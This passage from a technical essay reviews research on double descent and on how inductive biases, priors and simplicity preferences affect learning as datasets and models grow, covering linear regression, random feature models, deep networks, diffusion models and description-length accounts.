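Hastie and colleagues also study a case closer to what people usually mean by enlarging a model. The true function depends on many features, the model includes only some of them, and each added parameter brings in one more. The missing features act as extra noise. In one version, the missing fraction of the signal is (1 + N/D)^(−1.5). With a signal of 5 and noise of 1, the lowest error below the threshold is about 4.9, at N/D = 0.1. Above the threshold, the lowest error is about 4.3, near N/D = 3.5, so the second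 descent goes lower than the first. The error rises again to 4.6 at N/D = 10, because almost none of the signal is still missing, while the share lost by starting from zero keeps growing.

The rise can disappear when the features carry overlapping information. In another of their models, the labels depend on a small number of hidden variables, 20 in the plotted examples, and each feature is a noisy measurement of a combination of them. Extra features provide more measurements of the same hidden variables, so the noise averages out. Past the threshold, the error falls steadily as the number of features grows and is lowest with infinitely many.

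The minimum-norm solution suits this problem because the hidden variables affect many features at once. The model can use them through many small weights, which have a small sum of squares. The noise in a single feature affects only that feature, so exploiting it takes a large weight. The starting point, the optimiser and the number of free directions are the same as with independent features, but here the minimum-norm solution is closer to the true relationship.

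### Changing the basis

The choice of starting point is an optimiser bias. We can also change an architecture bias on its own, by changing the features while keeping the same set of functions. For example, any cubic can be written as a weighted sum of the powers 1, x, x² and x³, or of the first four Legendre polynomials, 1, x, (3x² − 1)/2 and (5x³ − 3x)/2. Both models have four parameters and can represent the same curves.

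Suppose we fit a cubic to three points on the line y = x, at x = −0.5, 0 and 0.5, using gradient descent from zero weights. If the features are powers of x, the result is roughly 0.94x + 0.24x³, which gives 1.18 at x = 1. If they are Legendre polynomials, the result is roughly 1.31x − 1.24x³, which gives 0.07. The results differ because gradient descent from zero finds the smallest weights that fit the points, and these produce a different curve in each basis. A fourth point at (1, 1) fully determines the cubic, so both bases then give the straight line.

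The difference comes from how much the features overlap. Averaged over the interval from −1 to 1, x¹⁰ and the tenth Legendre polynomial both have a mean square of 1/21, compared with 1 for a constant, so either one needs a squared weight 21 times as large to contribute as much. But x⁸ and x¹⁰ are almost the same curve on this interval, with a correlation of 0.99, while different Legendre polynomials are uncorrelated.

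Lavie and colleagues argue that, with the Legendre basis, gradient descent in effect fits the low-degree polynomials first and uses the high-degree ones for the remainder, including the noise. This holds when many points are spread over the interval, which is why the fit to three points could extrapolate so poorly. In their experiments, the test error depended much less on how they scaled the polynomials than on how many they used. They compared only scalings of a single basis, so this is weak evidence that architecture generally matters less than model size.

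### Ridge regression and the prior

The starting point of gradient descent can also be seen as the centre of a Bayesian prior, and its solution as what a Bayesian would conclude if the labels were exact. Ridge regression minimises the squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. A Bayesian gets the same weights by assuming that the labels have noise variance σ² and that each weight has a normal prior with mean zero and variance τ², where λ = σ²/τ². For the single example (1, 2) with label 5, and both variances equal to 1, the weights are (0.83, 1.67). Centring the prior on (4, 0) instead gives (4.17, 0.33). As the assumed noise shrinks towards zero, these weights approach (1, 2) and (4.2, 0.4), the solutions that gradient descent reached from (0, 0) and (4, 0).

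With a penalty of strength λ, the prior keeps some influence even in directions that the data constrain. Its share of the estimate in a given direction is λ/(λ + S), where S is the sum of the inputs' squared components along that direction. This is the weight a guess would get if it counted as λ measurements and were averaged with S real ones. In a direction that the data leave free, S is zero, so the prior determines the estimate entirely. In a constrained direction, S grows roughly in proportion to the number of examples, so the prior's share goes to zero if the number of parameters N stays fixed.

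The *Bernstein–von Mises theorem* extends this result well beyond linear regression. For a fixed number of parameters and enough independent data, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, the parameter setting that makes the data most probable. Neither the centre nor the spread of this distribution depends on the prior. *Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory clinical trials in the regulatory setting*, a tutorial review, states that the prior must be continuous and positive over the possible parameter values, which excludes priors that give the truth zero weight. The model must also be smooth, and different parameter settings must be distinguishable from the data. Neural networks generally fail the last condition, since many settings of their weights compute the same function.

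The Bernstein–von Mises theorem is the precise form of the claim that the prior's influence disappears as the dataset grows and model size stays fixed. It does not cover the case where the number of parameters grows too. The proof needs a region of parameter space large enough to hold nearly all of the posterior, yet small enough that the prior is almost constant across it. *Bernstein von Mises Theorems for Gaussian Regression with increasing number of regressors* (2010) explains that these two requirements become harder to meet together as the number of parameters rises.

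*Improved dimension dependence in the Bernstein-von Mises Theorem* (Katsevich, 2023) proves that the prior has little effect on the posterior when D is much larger than N², up to a factor that depends on the model. This holds for a broad class of models that includes logistic regression. Earlier proofs needed D to be much larger than N³. For a thousand parameters, the requirement drops from well over a billion examples to well over a million. In linear regression with normal noise, D only has to be much larger than N, under some conditions on the prior. These are sufficient conditions, so the prior may have little effect even with less data.

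All of them require the ratio D/N to grow without limit. If data and parameters grow in a fixed ratio, the prior's share settles at a constant. For example, a signal of 5 might be spread evenly over N weights, with noise of 1 and 20 examples per parameter. The matching prior has a variance of 5/N per weight, so λ is N/5, while S is about 20N. The prior's share is about 1 per cent, whether the model has a thousand parameters or a billion. Biases would be negligible in practice here because there are 20 examples per parameter, not because of the scale.

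### Infinitely many parameters

*On the Bernstein–von Mises Theorem with Infinite-Dimensional Parameters* (Freedman, 1999) shows what can go wrong when a model has infinitely many parameters. Its main example has an infinite list of unknown numbers and n noisy observations of the whole list. Under the prior, the i-th number is normally distributed with mean zero and variance 1/i², so numbers further down the list tend to be closer to zero. The Bayesian estimate of the i-th number is the average of its n observations multiplied by n/(n + i²).

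With 10,000 observations, that factor is 99.99 per cent for the first number, 50 per cent for the hundredth and 1 per cent for the thousandth. With a million observations, it is 50 per cent for the thousandth. Enough data will make the prior's effect on any particular number negligible, but however large the dataset, the prior still dominates for infinitely many numbers further down the list.

In Freedman's example, the estimate as a whole converges to the truth, but the Bayesian and repeated-sampling descriptions of its uncertainty disagree. The posterior distribution of the total squared distance between the estimate and the truth has a different spread from the distribution under repeated sampling. At some sample sizes, its centre is also off by an arbitrarily large multiple of that spread. A region with 95 per cent posterior probability therefore need not contain the truth in 95 per cent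 of repetitions.

The prior also affects how fast the estimate converges. If the true list looks like a typical draw from the prior, a hundred times as much data cuts the squared error by a factor of ten. But Freedman constructs lists, arbitrarily close to any given one, for which the error falls as slowly as we like. For one such list, the same increase in data cuts the squared error by a factor of only 1.6. These lists have probability zero under the prior, but that is a reason to ignore them only if one trusts the prior.

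Even with infinitely many parameters, the two distributions of the squared distance agree again in large samples if the prior variances shrink exponentially from one parameter to the next. Such a prior in effect limits the model to a few parameters. Freedman similarly concludes that in large finite models, the prior loses its influence only if observations greatly outnumber parameters.

### The limit of very wide models

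As parameters are added at fixed dataset size, the influence of a bias levels off. In the formula for the surviving share, going from 10 to 20 parameters per example raises the share only from 90 to 95 per cent. With independent features, the model ends up predicting whatever it predicted before training. It ends up with more useful predictions in a *random feature model*, which is a neural network whose weights are random and frozen in every layer but the last. The features of such a model are all functions of the same input, and they overlap heavily.

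Suppose the inputs are unit vectors in a plane, and each feature is +1 or −1 depending on which side of a random line through the origin the vector falls. The model's weights start at zero, and it is trained on one vector with label 1. Its prediction for any other vector is the fraction of features on which the two vectors agree minus the fraction on which they differ. A random line separates vectors 45 degrees apart a quarter of the time, so the expected prediction at that angle is 0.5. As the number of features N grows, the fitted function depends less on the random draw of features and approaches a fixed function. At 45 degrees, the standard deviation of the prediction falls from 0.087 with 100 features to 0.0087 with 10,000.

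It converges to the prediction of a *kernel* method, which compares inputs using a fixed measure of similarity, here the average agreement between their features. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) derives the exact equivalence between infinitely wide random feature models and kernel regression for any finite dataset. *Loop Corrections in Random Feature Models* (2026) describes how, at finite width, the similarity fluctuates around its average, which affects the error. But *Minimum complexity interpolation in random features models* (2021) reports that earlier work proved, under certain assumptions, that the test error is close to that of the kernel method once N reaches D raised to any power above 1.

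Making an overparameterised model wider mostly reduces the variance due to its random features. In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024), the average of 10,000 overparameterised random feature models trained on the same six points was indistinguishable from a single infinitely wide model. The variance due to the random features was roughly inversely proportional to their total number, whether they belonged to one wide model or to many narrower ones. This fits the explanation of double descent that Shah came to prefer, in which variance falls as networks get wider.

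Widening the model doesn't remove the influence of the bias itself. If each feature is instead the arrow's component along a random direction, the prediction at 45 degrees settles at 0.71 as the model widens, compared with 0.5 for the other kind of feature. So past a certain width, sensitivity to an architecture bias stops changing, and only more data can reduce it.

These results apply to neural networks only when training barely changes the weights, so that the network behaves like a linear model on its initial features. Lavie and colleagues call this the lazy regime and note that practical networks often operate far from it. Hastie and colleagues give the same warning about their own formulas. When a network learns its features, the similarity measure adapts to the training data, and neither the initial features nor the number of free directions alone determines the function it learns.

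## Double descent in deep networks

For linear regression, we have formulas for where test error peaks and how much of an inductive bias remains on either side of the peak. Nobody has such formulas for deep networks, so researchers train networks of many sizes and plot their test errors. The plots show clearly where the peak is, but they are only indirect evidence about inductive biases.

### The first experiments

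Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) named double descent in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, although Wilson traces the pattern to work by Manfred Opper some three decades earlier. Belkin and colleagues expected larger models to find simpler functions, meaning ones with smaller coefficients, which tend to be smoother. When they fitted ten points using random features, a scaled measure of the coefficients' size fell from about 695 with 40 features to 159 with 4,000.

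Belkin and colleagues' neural network experiment is harder to interpret. They trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 images of handwritten digits. Each image has ten outputs to fit, one per digit, so the threshold came at about 40,000 parameters, or 50 hidden units. As Shah objected, the networks reused the weights of smaller ones only below the threshold. Those networks also trained with a shrinking step size and stopped once they classified every training image correctly. Above the threshold, each network trained for 6,000 passes through the data at a fixed step size. The optimiser's bias therefore changed at the same point as the direction of the curve. Belkin and colleagues reported that double descent was still "clearly discernible" without weight reuse.

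Belkin and colleagues doubted that the second descent was relevant to the largest datasets of the time. ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in a thousand classes, might take a billion parameters to fit exactly, more than many networks trained on it had. They thought the classical U-shaped curve was a better guide in such cases.

### Effective model complexity

OpenAI's paper, *Deep Double Descent* (2019), used the same training procedure on both sides of the threshold. Parameter counts don't determine where the threshold falls for deep networks, so the paper defined the *effective model complexity* of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which its average training error is close to zero (in practice, at most 0.1). For linear regression with N independent features, trained to convergence, the effective complexity is N. For a deep network, it also depends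 on the labels and the length of training. A network that can fit 50,000 correctly labelled images might fit only 30,000 if a fifth of the labels are wrong, and fewer still if training stops early.

The researchers proposed that any change that increases effective complexity will lower test error if effective complexity is well below or well above the number of examples, but may raise or lower it if the two are close. They could not define "close" precisely, and wrote that the width of this critical region depends on the data and the training procedure in ways they did not fully understand. The proposal covers only neural networks on natural data, and it can't hold for every learning method. In the linear example where each new parameter adds a missing feature, error starts to rise again at about 3.5 parameters per example, well past the threshold.

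### Wider networks and longer training

In the main experiments, the researchers trained ResNet18, a standard 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with ten and a hundred classes. They varied the width of all the layers together, up to the standard size and, in some runs, beyond it. They trained each network for 4,000 passes through the data with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. They randomly shifted and flipped the training images but used no weight decay. They also trained transformers of different widths to translate between languages.

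| Task and network | Wrong labels added | Peak as width grows | Peak during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | None | No | No |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 10 to 20% | Yes | Yes |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | None | Yes | No |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 10 to 20% | Yes | Yes |
| Translation, transformer | None | Yes | No |

On CIFAR-10 with correct labels, test error levelled off around the threshold, and this plateau turned into a peak as the share of wrong labels grew. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) also reports that label noise strengthens the peak and moves it towards larger models, and that a peak at the threshold does not always occur in deep learning.

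The second and last columns are relevant to Shah's complaint that most of the experiments needed wrong labels to produce a peak. Some experiments produced one without added noise, but on harder tasks. OpenAI's researchers think label noise acts as a substitute for task difficulty. Suppose the wrong labels followed a deterministic rule too complicated for the network to learn. An ideal classifier would make no errors, but the network would face the same problem as with random labels, so its test error should show the same peak. By this argument, the peak depends on the mismatch between the task and the functions the network can easily represent.

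Test error can also peak while a single network is training. With 20 per cent of labels wrong, a large ResNet18's error fell, rose and fell again. A medium-sized network's error fell and then rose, so stopping early was best. A small network's error only fell. The researchers attribute this to effective complexity increasing with training time, which takes the large network past the threshold. They found the pattern with three optimisers and three step-size schedules. In some runs with 10 per cent wrong labels, the final error was lower than the first minimum.

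The architecture, data and update rule stay the same between the rise in test error and its second fall, so the improvement must come from further training. In their blog post *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) write that SGD's implicit bias leads it to good solutions "for reasons we don't yet understand".

### When more data raised test error

In the translation experiment, OpenAI's researchers compared transformers trained on either 4,000 or 18,000 examples from a German–English collection of TED talks. They varied the width of the networks and trained each for 80,000 steps, without adding wrong labels. Most networks did better with 18,000 examples, but the larger dataset moved the peak in test error towards larger networks, and some networks of intermediate size did worse. More data also increases test error in linear regression as the number of examples approaches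 the number of parameters.

This result depends on training every network to the end. When the researchers instead compared the networks at their best points during training, the larger dataset always gave lower error. They reported no case in which more data hurt when networks were compared this way, though they knew of no reason why one could not exist.

### Changing data and parameters separately

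The experiment closest to a test of the two claims about scale used five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with 20 per cent of the labels wrong. OpenAI's researchers trained networks of many widths on datasets of many sizes and plotted test error for every combination. Test error peaked along the interpolation threshold.

The effect of enlarging only the dataset depends on the network's size relative to the interpolation threshold. More images lowered the error of small networks, which were already below the threshold, and of large ones, which stayed above it. For networks in between, the harm of moving towards the peak in error near the threshold roughly cancelled the benefit of more images. At some widths, four times as many images gave no improvement.

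If only the width grows, test error falls, rises to a peak and falls again. This peak, or ridge, occurs at larger widths for larger datasets. If width and dataset size both grow, the result depends on how quickly each does. In a similar grid of model and dataset sizes for random feature models, the ridge followed the line where the number of features equals the number of examples, so doubling both keeps a model on the same side of the ridge.

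Neither claim about scale implies a ridge. Under Shah's rule, the influence of an inductive bias should fall steadily in one direction on the grid and rise steadily in the other. But the grid shows test error, which can switch between rising and falling even when influence does not, as it does in linear regression.

To measure sensitivity, we would have to train networks with two different biases at the same point on the grid and compare their predictions. Test error can't replace this comparison, because two networks that each misclassify 10 per cent of the test images might agree on every image or disagree on as many as 20 per cent. OpenAI's researchers trained networks with both SGD and Adam across a range of widths, as this measurement requires, but they reported error rather than disagreement. Test error is evidence about benefit, but to say how much of the error a bias removes, we also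 need a second curve for networks trained with a different bias.

A reader of the blog post by Nakkiran and colleagues came closer to measuring sensitivity. The post included a degree-1,000 polynomial that passed through noisy points and still followed the true curve closely. Its features were Legendre polynomials, whose unequal sizes favour low degrees. The reader rescaled them all to the same size and found that the fit became much worse. Nakkiran and colleagues tried the same rescaling with degree 10,000 and got a fairly smooth curve with narrow spikes. Rescaling did not change the points, the number of coefficients or the set of available curves, so the difference came from the bias alone.

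### Early stopping and tuned penalties

Many of the peaks disappear if we stop training at the best moment. OpenAI's researchers consider this consistent with their proposal, since a network never reaches the threshold if training stops before it fits its data. They found one exception, ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 with correct labels, where a peak remained even with the best stopping point for each width. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that early stopping may be why scaling studies of language models and vision transformers generally find no double descent.

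A penalty on large weights can also remove the peak, but its strength matters. When OpenAI's researchers added weight decay to convolutional networks without tuning it for each size, the peak remained. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) proved in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* that, for ridge regression on independent normal features, more data never increases the expected error if the penalty has its best value. That value is Nσ²/r², where r² is again the sum of the squared true weights and σ² is the noise variance.

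Their proof considers one direction in weight space at a time. With the best penalty λ, each direction contributes σ²/(S + λ) to the error, where S is the sum of the inputs' squared components along that direction. Adding a training example never lowers S, so each contribution falls or stays the same. Without a penalty, a direction with nonzero S contributes σ²/S, which is very large when S is close to zero.

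In their main example, the model has 500 features, the signal is 1 and the noise variance is 0.25, so the best penalty is 125. A direction where S is 0.01 adds 25 to the unpenalised model's error and 0.002 to the penalised model's. The table gives the total error, calculated from the formulas for large models and excluding the noise in new labels.

| Examples | Error without a penalty | Error with the best penalty |
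|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 450 | 2.35 | 0.43 |
| 500 | Unbounded | 0.39 |
| 550 | 2.50 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

The penalty helps most at the threshold, so like early stopping it is a bias that gives up some fit for a large benefit there. This supports Shah's argument that a penalty should already help a network there, although the weight decay result suggests that a fixed penalty can be too weak.

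Nakkiran and colleagues also proved that, with the best penalty, larger models are never worse in a setting where the model sees a random projection of the input. In experiments, they found the same steady improvement for random feature classifiers and convolutional networks. However, they constructed a case, with an unusual distribution of inputs and noise that varies between examples, in which more data increases the error even with the best ridge penalty. The best penalty also depends on the signal and the noise, so in practice people choose it by testing several strengths on separate data.

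### Averaging and variance

Wilson and Izmailov report in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) that averaging many networks can entirely remove a prominent double descent. Their method, MultiSWAG, trains several networks from different random starting weights, fits a normal distribution around each solution, then samples networks from all of these distributions and averages their predictions. This approximates Bayesian averaging over every setting of the weights in proportion to its posterior probability. They also report that MultiSWAG does much better than sampling around a single solution.

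This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that effectively only one function fits the data at the threshold. If that were true of deep networks, all the starting points would lead to the same predictions, and averaging over them would add nothing. Some of the gain may arise because the sampled networks need not fit the data exactly. Still, averaging over several starting points works better than sampling around one solution, which suggests that networks from different starts make different predictions.

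Bayesian methods do not rule out double descent in general. *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) finds that a Bayesian's expected error can fall a second time as models grow, because of the prior placed on the parameters at each model size. By contrast, an estimator that is optimal for the distribution of true functions can't get worse on average with more data, since it could ignore the extra examples. So whether a Bayesian's error peaks depends on the prior, as Hubinger's and Shah's exchange about likelihood descent suggested.

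The success of averaging fits the explanation that Yang and colleagues proposed and Shah came to prefer, in which variance rises and then falls as networks get wider. OpenAI's researchers tested a similar idea by training sets of five ResNet18s on CIFAR-10, each with its own random selection of wrong labels, and having the five vote on every test image. Voting reduces variance but can't correct an error that most of the networks share. Voting helped most around the threshold, so a large part of the peak there comes from errors that depend on which labels are wrong.

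We can't judge how much influence an inductive bias has from low variance alone. Past the interpolation threshold, adding parameters lowers variance, and the training procedure's preferences determine more of the result. But in models below the threshold, adding examples also lowers variance, and there the data determine more of the result.

### Two kinds of complexity on one axis

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that the peaks Belkin and colleagues found outside neural networks appear because the horizontal axis combines two ways of adding parameters. They repeated the experiment with decision trees on 10,000 images of digits. A tree can gain parameters by adding leaves only until each leaf contains images of a single class. After that, the only way to add parameters is to average more trees.

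Curth and colleagues varied the number of trees and the number of leaves per tree one at a time. Error fell, or fell and then rose, as the trees gained leaves, and it fell and levelled off as they added trees. A double descent appeared only when they joined the two curves, and they could move or remove the peak by changing the number of leaves at which they switched from adding leaves to adding trees. They found the same for boosting, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the previous ones.

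Linear regression with the minimum-norm solution has two ways of adding parameters, and it switches from one to the other at the threshold. Curth and colleagues prove that, past the threshold, this solution is the same as the result of a two-step procedure. The first step compresses the features into as many combinations as there are examples, without using the labels. The second fits ordinary least squares to those combinations. With 100 examples, the model therefore fits 100 coefficients whether it has 1,000 features or 2,000, and the additional features only change the combinations.

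Curth and colleagues varied the number of compressed features and the number of surplus features separately, which produced curves with peaks away from the threshold and even curves with several peaks. They also proposed a measure of the effective number of parameters a model uses on new inputs. This number stops rising past the threshold, and plotting error against it turned the double descents back into U-shaped curves.

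In Shah's rule, the bias is fixed and gains influence as parameters are added. In Curth and colleagues' account, the added parameters also change the bias itself, because they alter the combinations of features that the model fits. Lower error past the threshold could then come from a better bias as well as a more influential one. Their evidence covers trees, boosting and linear regression. The ResNet18 experiments involved no deliberate change of method at the threshold, but neither did the linear regression experiments, where there was a hidden switch, so one remains possible in deep networks.

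### Strong biases and wrong labels

Aerni, Milanta and colleagues (2023) show in *Strong Inductive Biases Provably Prevent Harmless Interpolation* that the harm from fitting wrong labels depends on the strength of a network's inductive bias as well as its size, so the second descent alone does not show that every large network can fit wrong labels with little harm. They varied the filter size in convolutional networks, where a small filter creates a strong bias towards functions that depend on small patches of the image.

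They generated images of scattered circles or crosses no larger than 5 by 5 pixels, so their smallest filter, also 5 by 5, suited the task exactly. They trained on 200 images and compared networks that fitted every label with networks stopped at the best point. With correct labels, the smallest filter gave the lowest error, and fitting every label did no harm at any filter size. With 20 per cent of the labels wrong, fitting every label was still harmless for large filters, but did more harm the smaller the filter. At the best stopping point, networks with small filters had learned none of the wrong labels, while those with large filters had learned all of them.

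A second experiment used satellite photographs, whose correct labels don't depend on the image's orientation. Aerni and colleagues strengthened the network's bias towards rotational invariance by adding rotated copies of each training image. One extra copy of each, rotated by 180 degrees, was enough to make fitting wrong labels harmful. This test is less clean than changing the filter, because each copy of a mislabelled image gives the network another wrong label to fit.

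Aerni and colleagues proved a corresponding result for kernel regression. When the filters are small enough, the solution that fits every noisy label is worse than the best ridge solution, and its disadvantage grows with the amount of data. When the filters are large, the two improve at the same rate. Small filters impose a strong bias, which reduces the error that would remain without noise but makes the solution more sensitive to noise. Intuitively, a network restricted to small patches can't use an image's overall layout to fit a wrong label. It has to change its response to some patch, which also affects its output on other images with similar patches.

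Aerni and colleagues made the convolutional layer much wider while keeping the filter at 5 by 5 pixels, and the gap between fitting every label and stopping early remained large, although double descent would predict that it disappears as networks get larger. The strength of an inductive bias can therefore decide whether its benefit survives when the network fits noise, even far past the interpolation threshold.

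### Diffusion models

In diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, the second descent can leave the model worse than before. In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) trained networks with between 29,000 and 240 million parameters on small greyscale photographs of faces. Each network was trained to predict the noise in several noisy copies of each photograph. Every pixel of every copy is a number to fit, so with 2,048 photographs of 1,024 pixels and eight copies of each, the threshold should come at about 17 million parameters. They found peaks roughly where this calculation places them.

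Test error fell, rose to a peak and fell again, but settled above its first minimum. Urfin and colleagues separated the error into statistical bias and variance. Variance fell after the peak, as it does in image classification. Statistical bias, which keeps falling in image classification, started to grow before the peak and then levelled off at a high value.

They attribute this to the training objective. The best way to remove noise from noisy copies of the training photographs is to pull each copy back towards its original. A large enough network learns to do this, even for noise it has not seen, and then it generates copies of its training data. The optimiser still selects among functions that fit, as it does in regression, and finds one that handles new noise on the training photographs well, but that function memorises the photographs. In a simplified model that they solved exactly,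 the test error began to rise when the number of random features reached the number of training examples, however many noisy copies there were.

In practice, developers use a new noisy copy of each image at every pass through the data, often around 2,000 copies per image. By the same count, this would put the threshold for 2,048 photographs at more than four billion parameters, so networks of ordinary size are on the rising part of the curve before the peak. With early stopping, however, the test error fell steadily as networks grew. A separate measure of image quality still showed a double descent.

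Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, varied dataset size and model size separately, using 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images and networks of 3 to 201 million parameters. Memorisation began later with more images, in proportion to the size of the dataset, and sooner with more parameters. Both changes improved the best match between generated and real images before memorisation began. Marion and Wu conclude that the ratio of model capacity to data can't explain these results, since adding data and adding parameters have opposite effects on memorisation but the same effect on quality.

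### What follows for the two claims

The first claim was that inductive biases become negligible as datasets and models both grow. Double descent is good evidence against this for models that stay past the threshold, because their test errors differ even though they all fit the training data. Growth alone doesn't change this, because the ridge moves to larger models as the dataset grows. But double descent doesn't show whether real systems stay past the threshold. Belkin and colleagues already doubted that models trained on ImageNet do, and the second descent is not evidence for or against the claim for models that never fit their training data.

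The double descent experiments with deep networks are compatible with Shah's rule but don't confirm it. The rule concerns how much a bias changes the predictions, and none of the experiments measured how far predictions diverge when one bias replaces another across a range of dataset and model sizes. The translation models that got worse with more data don't contradict the rule, since a model can do badly precisely because its biases have lost their influence. The second descent doesn't confirm the rule either, because Curth and colleagues' work suggests that added parameters can improve the bias itself, and in diffusion models, adding parameters without early stopping made the results worse.

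## The preference for simple functions as data and models grow

Researchers often describe the inductive bias of neural networks as a preference for simple functions. Test error, which the double descent experiments measured, is only indirect evidence of it. Other studies measure simplicity directly, or give a network a choice between an easy feature and a harder one, and they find that adding data and adding parameters have different effects.

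### Two-part description length

We can define simplicity by the length of a message. Suppose a sender wants to transmit the labels of a dataset to someone who already has the inputs. The sender first transmits a rule that predicts the labels, then the corrections needed to recover them exactly. The *two-part description length* is the total number of bits:

L(rule) + Σ −log₂ p(label | input)

The first term is the length of the rule. In the second, p is the probability that the rule assigns to the correct label, so a confident correct prediction adds almost nothing to the total and a prediction with p = 1/2 adds one bit. A learner that follows the *minimum description length* principle chooses the rule with the smallest total.

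Suppose a complex rule takes 200 more bits to write down than a simple one but saves 0.3 bits per example. With 100 examples it saves only 30 bits, so the learner chooses the simple rule. Above about 667 examples, it saves more than 200 bits, so the learner chooses the complex rule.

In Bayesian terms, the 200 extra bits give the complex rule a prior weight 2²⁰⁰ times smaller. The preference stays at 200 bits at every dataset size, but its effect on the choice disappears as examples accumulate. A second learner with a preference of 400 bits would switch at about 1,333 examples. The two learners choose different rules only between 667 and 1,333 examples, so enough data removes the sensitivity to the bias, as Shah's rule implies. But if the complex rule saves no bits because a shortcut predicts the training labels equally well, no amount of data will cause a switch.

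### From shortcuts to complex features

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested whether real networks switch features where this calculation predicts. Their networks had to decide whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. In one experiment, the digit's shape always gave the right answer, and its colour did so for 75 per cent of images. Colour is easier to learn, but correcting the errors of a rule based on it takes about 0.81 bits per label.

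To predict the switch, the researchers estimated the length of each rule in bits. They trained networks on increasing numbers of examples in which only one feature was informative, and added up the extra error the networks made before they had fully learned the feature. If a network averages 0.4 bits of error per label over its first 1,000 examples and its error eventually falls to 0.1, the rule is about 300 bits long. A feature therefore counts as simple if this kind of network can learn it from few examples.

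The networks relied on colour when trained on little data and on shape when trained on more. The change happened close to the predicted dataset size, but it was gradual, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch. When Marty and colleagues made colour less reliable, the networks switched to shape with less data.

In a second experiment, more data eventually made the networks less robust. The shape now gave the right label only 85 per cent of the time, and colour alone did not predict the label. Each image also carried one of 100 small watermarks, which determined how to interpret the colour. A network that memorised the watermarks could predict every label, but its rule would fail on images with new watermarks. The networks relied on shape most at intermediate dataset sizes, then switched to using the watermarks as the data grew. They switched later when there were more watermarks to memorise.

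The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across all configurations. This is good evidence that the trade-off describes how these networks select features, but the theory doesn't predict which features are simple. Simplicity is inferred from how quickly the same kind of network learns each feature alone, and another architecture could rank the features differently. Every network had two hidden layers of 256 units, so the experiments test the effect of data but not of model size.

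### When more data slows training

The calculation also assumes that training finds the best rule. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, studied a task where training often fails to do so. The inputs are strings of bits, and the label is a *parity* function, which depends on whether a hidden half of the positions contains an odd or even number of ones. Longer strings make the function harder to learn, because no single position in the hidden half gives any information about the label.

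Paren compared transformers with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain networks of fully connected layers. Both learned the rule for 16-bit strings from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of the 65,536 possible strings, and got new strings right. They could have memorised the examples instead, so the biases of both architectures favoured the general rule.

With ten times as many examples and the same 10,000 updates, the MLPs could learn strings of up to 22 bits, but the transformers got worse. The table gives the transformers' accuracy on 18-bit strings. In the last two columns, the number of updates grows with the dataset, so the transformers train on each example about 320 times.

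| Training examples | Training accuracy, fixed updates | Test accuracy, fixed updates | Training accuracy, scaled updates | Test accuracy, scaled updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99% | 54% | 82% | 49% |
| 8,000 | 89% | 76% | 87% | 71% |
| 24,000 | 59% | 55% | 79% | 61% |
| 80,000 | 51% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

With a fixed number of updates, the transformers memorised a training set of 2,400 examples but could not fit one of 80,000. The extra examples slowed the search for the rule without making it harder to identify. Increasing the number of updates with the dataset size solved the problem for 18-bit strings. At 22 bits, the transformers fitted 240,000 examples less well than 24,000, despite ten times as many updates, but test accuracy was higher with the larger dataset (70 against 60 per cent).

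Paren also trained the networks with some incorrect labels. The transformers performed better with this noise, while the MLPs were better at learning long parities, and larger datasets increased both differences. These results don't clearly contradict Shah's rule, because it assumes that models fit their data and some of these did not. When Paren gave the networks two features to choose from and scaled the transformers' updates, both architectures used the better feature once they had at least 80,000 examples. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of inductive bias, since the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as MLPs with the same width setting, as well as different learning rates and regularisation.

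### Wilson's argument about model size

Wilson argues that larger networks often have stronger inductive biases than smaller ones, even though they are more flexible. Adding parameters lets a network represent more functions, but in his view it also strengthens the preference for compressible functions. He even says that a larger network can take up less memory after training than a smaller one.

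Wilson calls the reason for this an open question but offers an intuition based on volume. A solution is *flat* if changing the weights slightly in any direction barely increases the error, so a flat solution lies in a wide region of good solutions. If one region is twice as wide as another in every direction, it has about a thousand times the volume with 10 parameters and about a million times with 20, so training should be much more likely to end up there. Wilson also cites experiments in which randomly sampled weights that fit the data generalise well, which suggests that the preference doesn't depend on gradient descent.

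His evidence that larger networks are simpler comes from studies of flatness, language models and compression. He co-authored all of them, so they are less independent than their range of methods might suggest.

### Effective dimensionality

Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, measured how many parameters the data actually determine. They started from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Each of its eigenvalues λᵢ measures how sharply the loss curves in one direction of weight space. The *effective dimensionality* is

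N_eff = Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + z)

where z is a positive constant. A direction with λᵢ much larger than z adds almost 1 to the sum, while a nearly flat one adds almost nothing. With z = 1 and eigenvalues of 100, 10, 1 and 0.01, a model with four parameters has an effective dimensionality of about 2.4.

In ridge regression, where z is the strength of the penalty, each term in the effective dimensionality is the share of the estimate that comes from the data, and the rest comes from the prior. A lower effective dimensionality therefore means that the data determine the estimate in fewer directions, so effective dimensionality measures the influence of the inductive bias at least as directly as it measures simplicity.

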